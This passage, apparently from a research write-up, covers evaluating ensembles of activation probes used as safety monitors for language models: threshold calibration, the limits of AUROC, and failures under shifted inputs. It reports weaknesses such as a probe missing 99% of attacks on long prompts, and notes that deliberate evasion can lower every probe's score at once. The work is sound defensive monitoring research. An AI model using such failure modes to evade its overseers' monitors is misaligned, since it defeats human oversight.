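independent benign cases. That is 59 cases for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web application, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but there were only 23 independent benign cases for calibration, too few to certify any threshold even at 10%. An any-probe rule that gives each of ten probes a tenth of a 1% budget needs about 3,000 cases. Treating the highest of the ten standardised scores as one monitor, with one threshold, needs only 299 and takes the correlations into account automatically.

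The evaluation then has to compare the ensemble with the baseline from the previous section, a single tuned probe trained on all the members' data. Both should use the same layers, test cases and total false-alarm rate. The best single member is a second useful baseline.

AUROC is a poor basis for this comparison. In an exploratory analysis, Gao trained a refusal monitor for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm budget it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for a 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%. Optimising for the top of the score range therefore does not guarantee better performance there.

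These measurements need repeating on inputs that differ from the original ones, with the thresholds unchanged. Gao set thresholds for prompt injection to allow false alarms in at most 10% of cases, but the rate reached 18.7% for the main probe on the test set and 20% for the combined monitor. Changing the inputs can also reveal differences between probes that don't show up on ordinary data. Kramár and colleagues tested two linear probes trained in the same way. The first averaged its scores over tokens, and the second took the highest moving average. On short attacks, the first missed 14% and the second missed 11%. On long prompts, the first missed 99% of attacks and the second missed 2%, but the second also gave false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

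Role-play and compliance tests like those of von Klinski and colleagues also belong in this step, because they can reveal a mistake that all the probes share. Deliberate evasion is an even harder case, because one change to an input may lower every probe's score at once.
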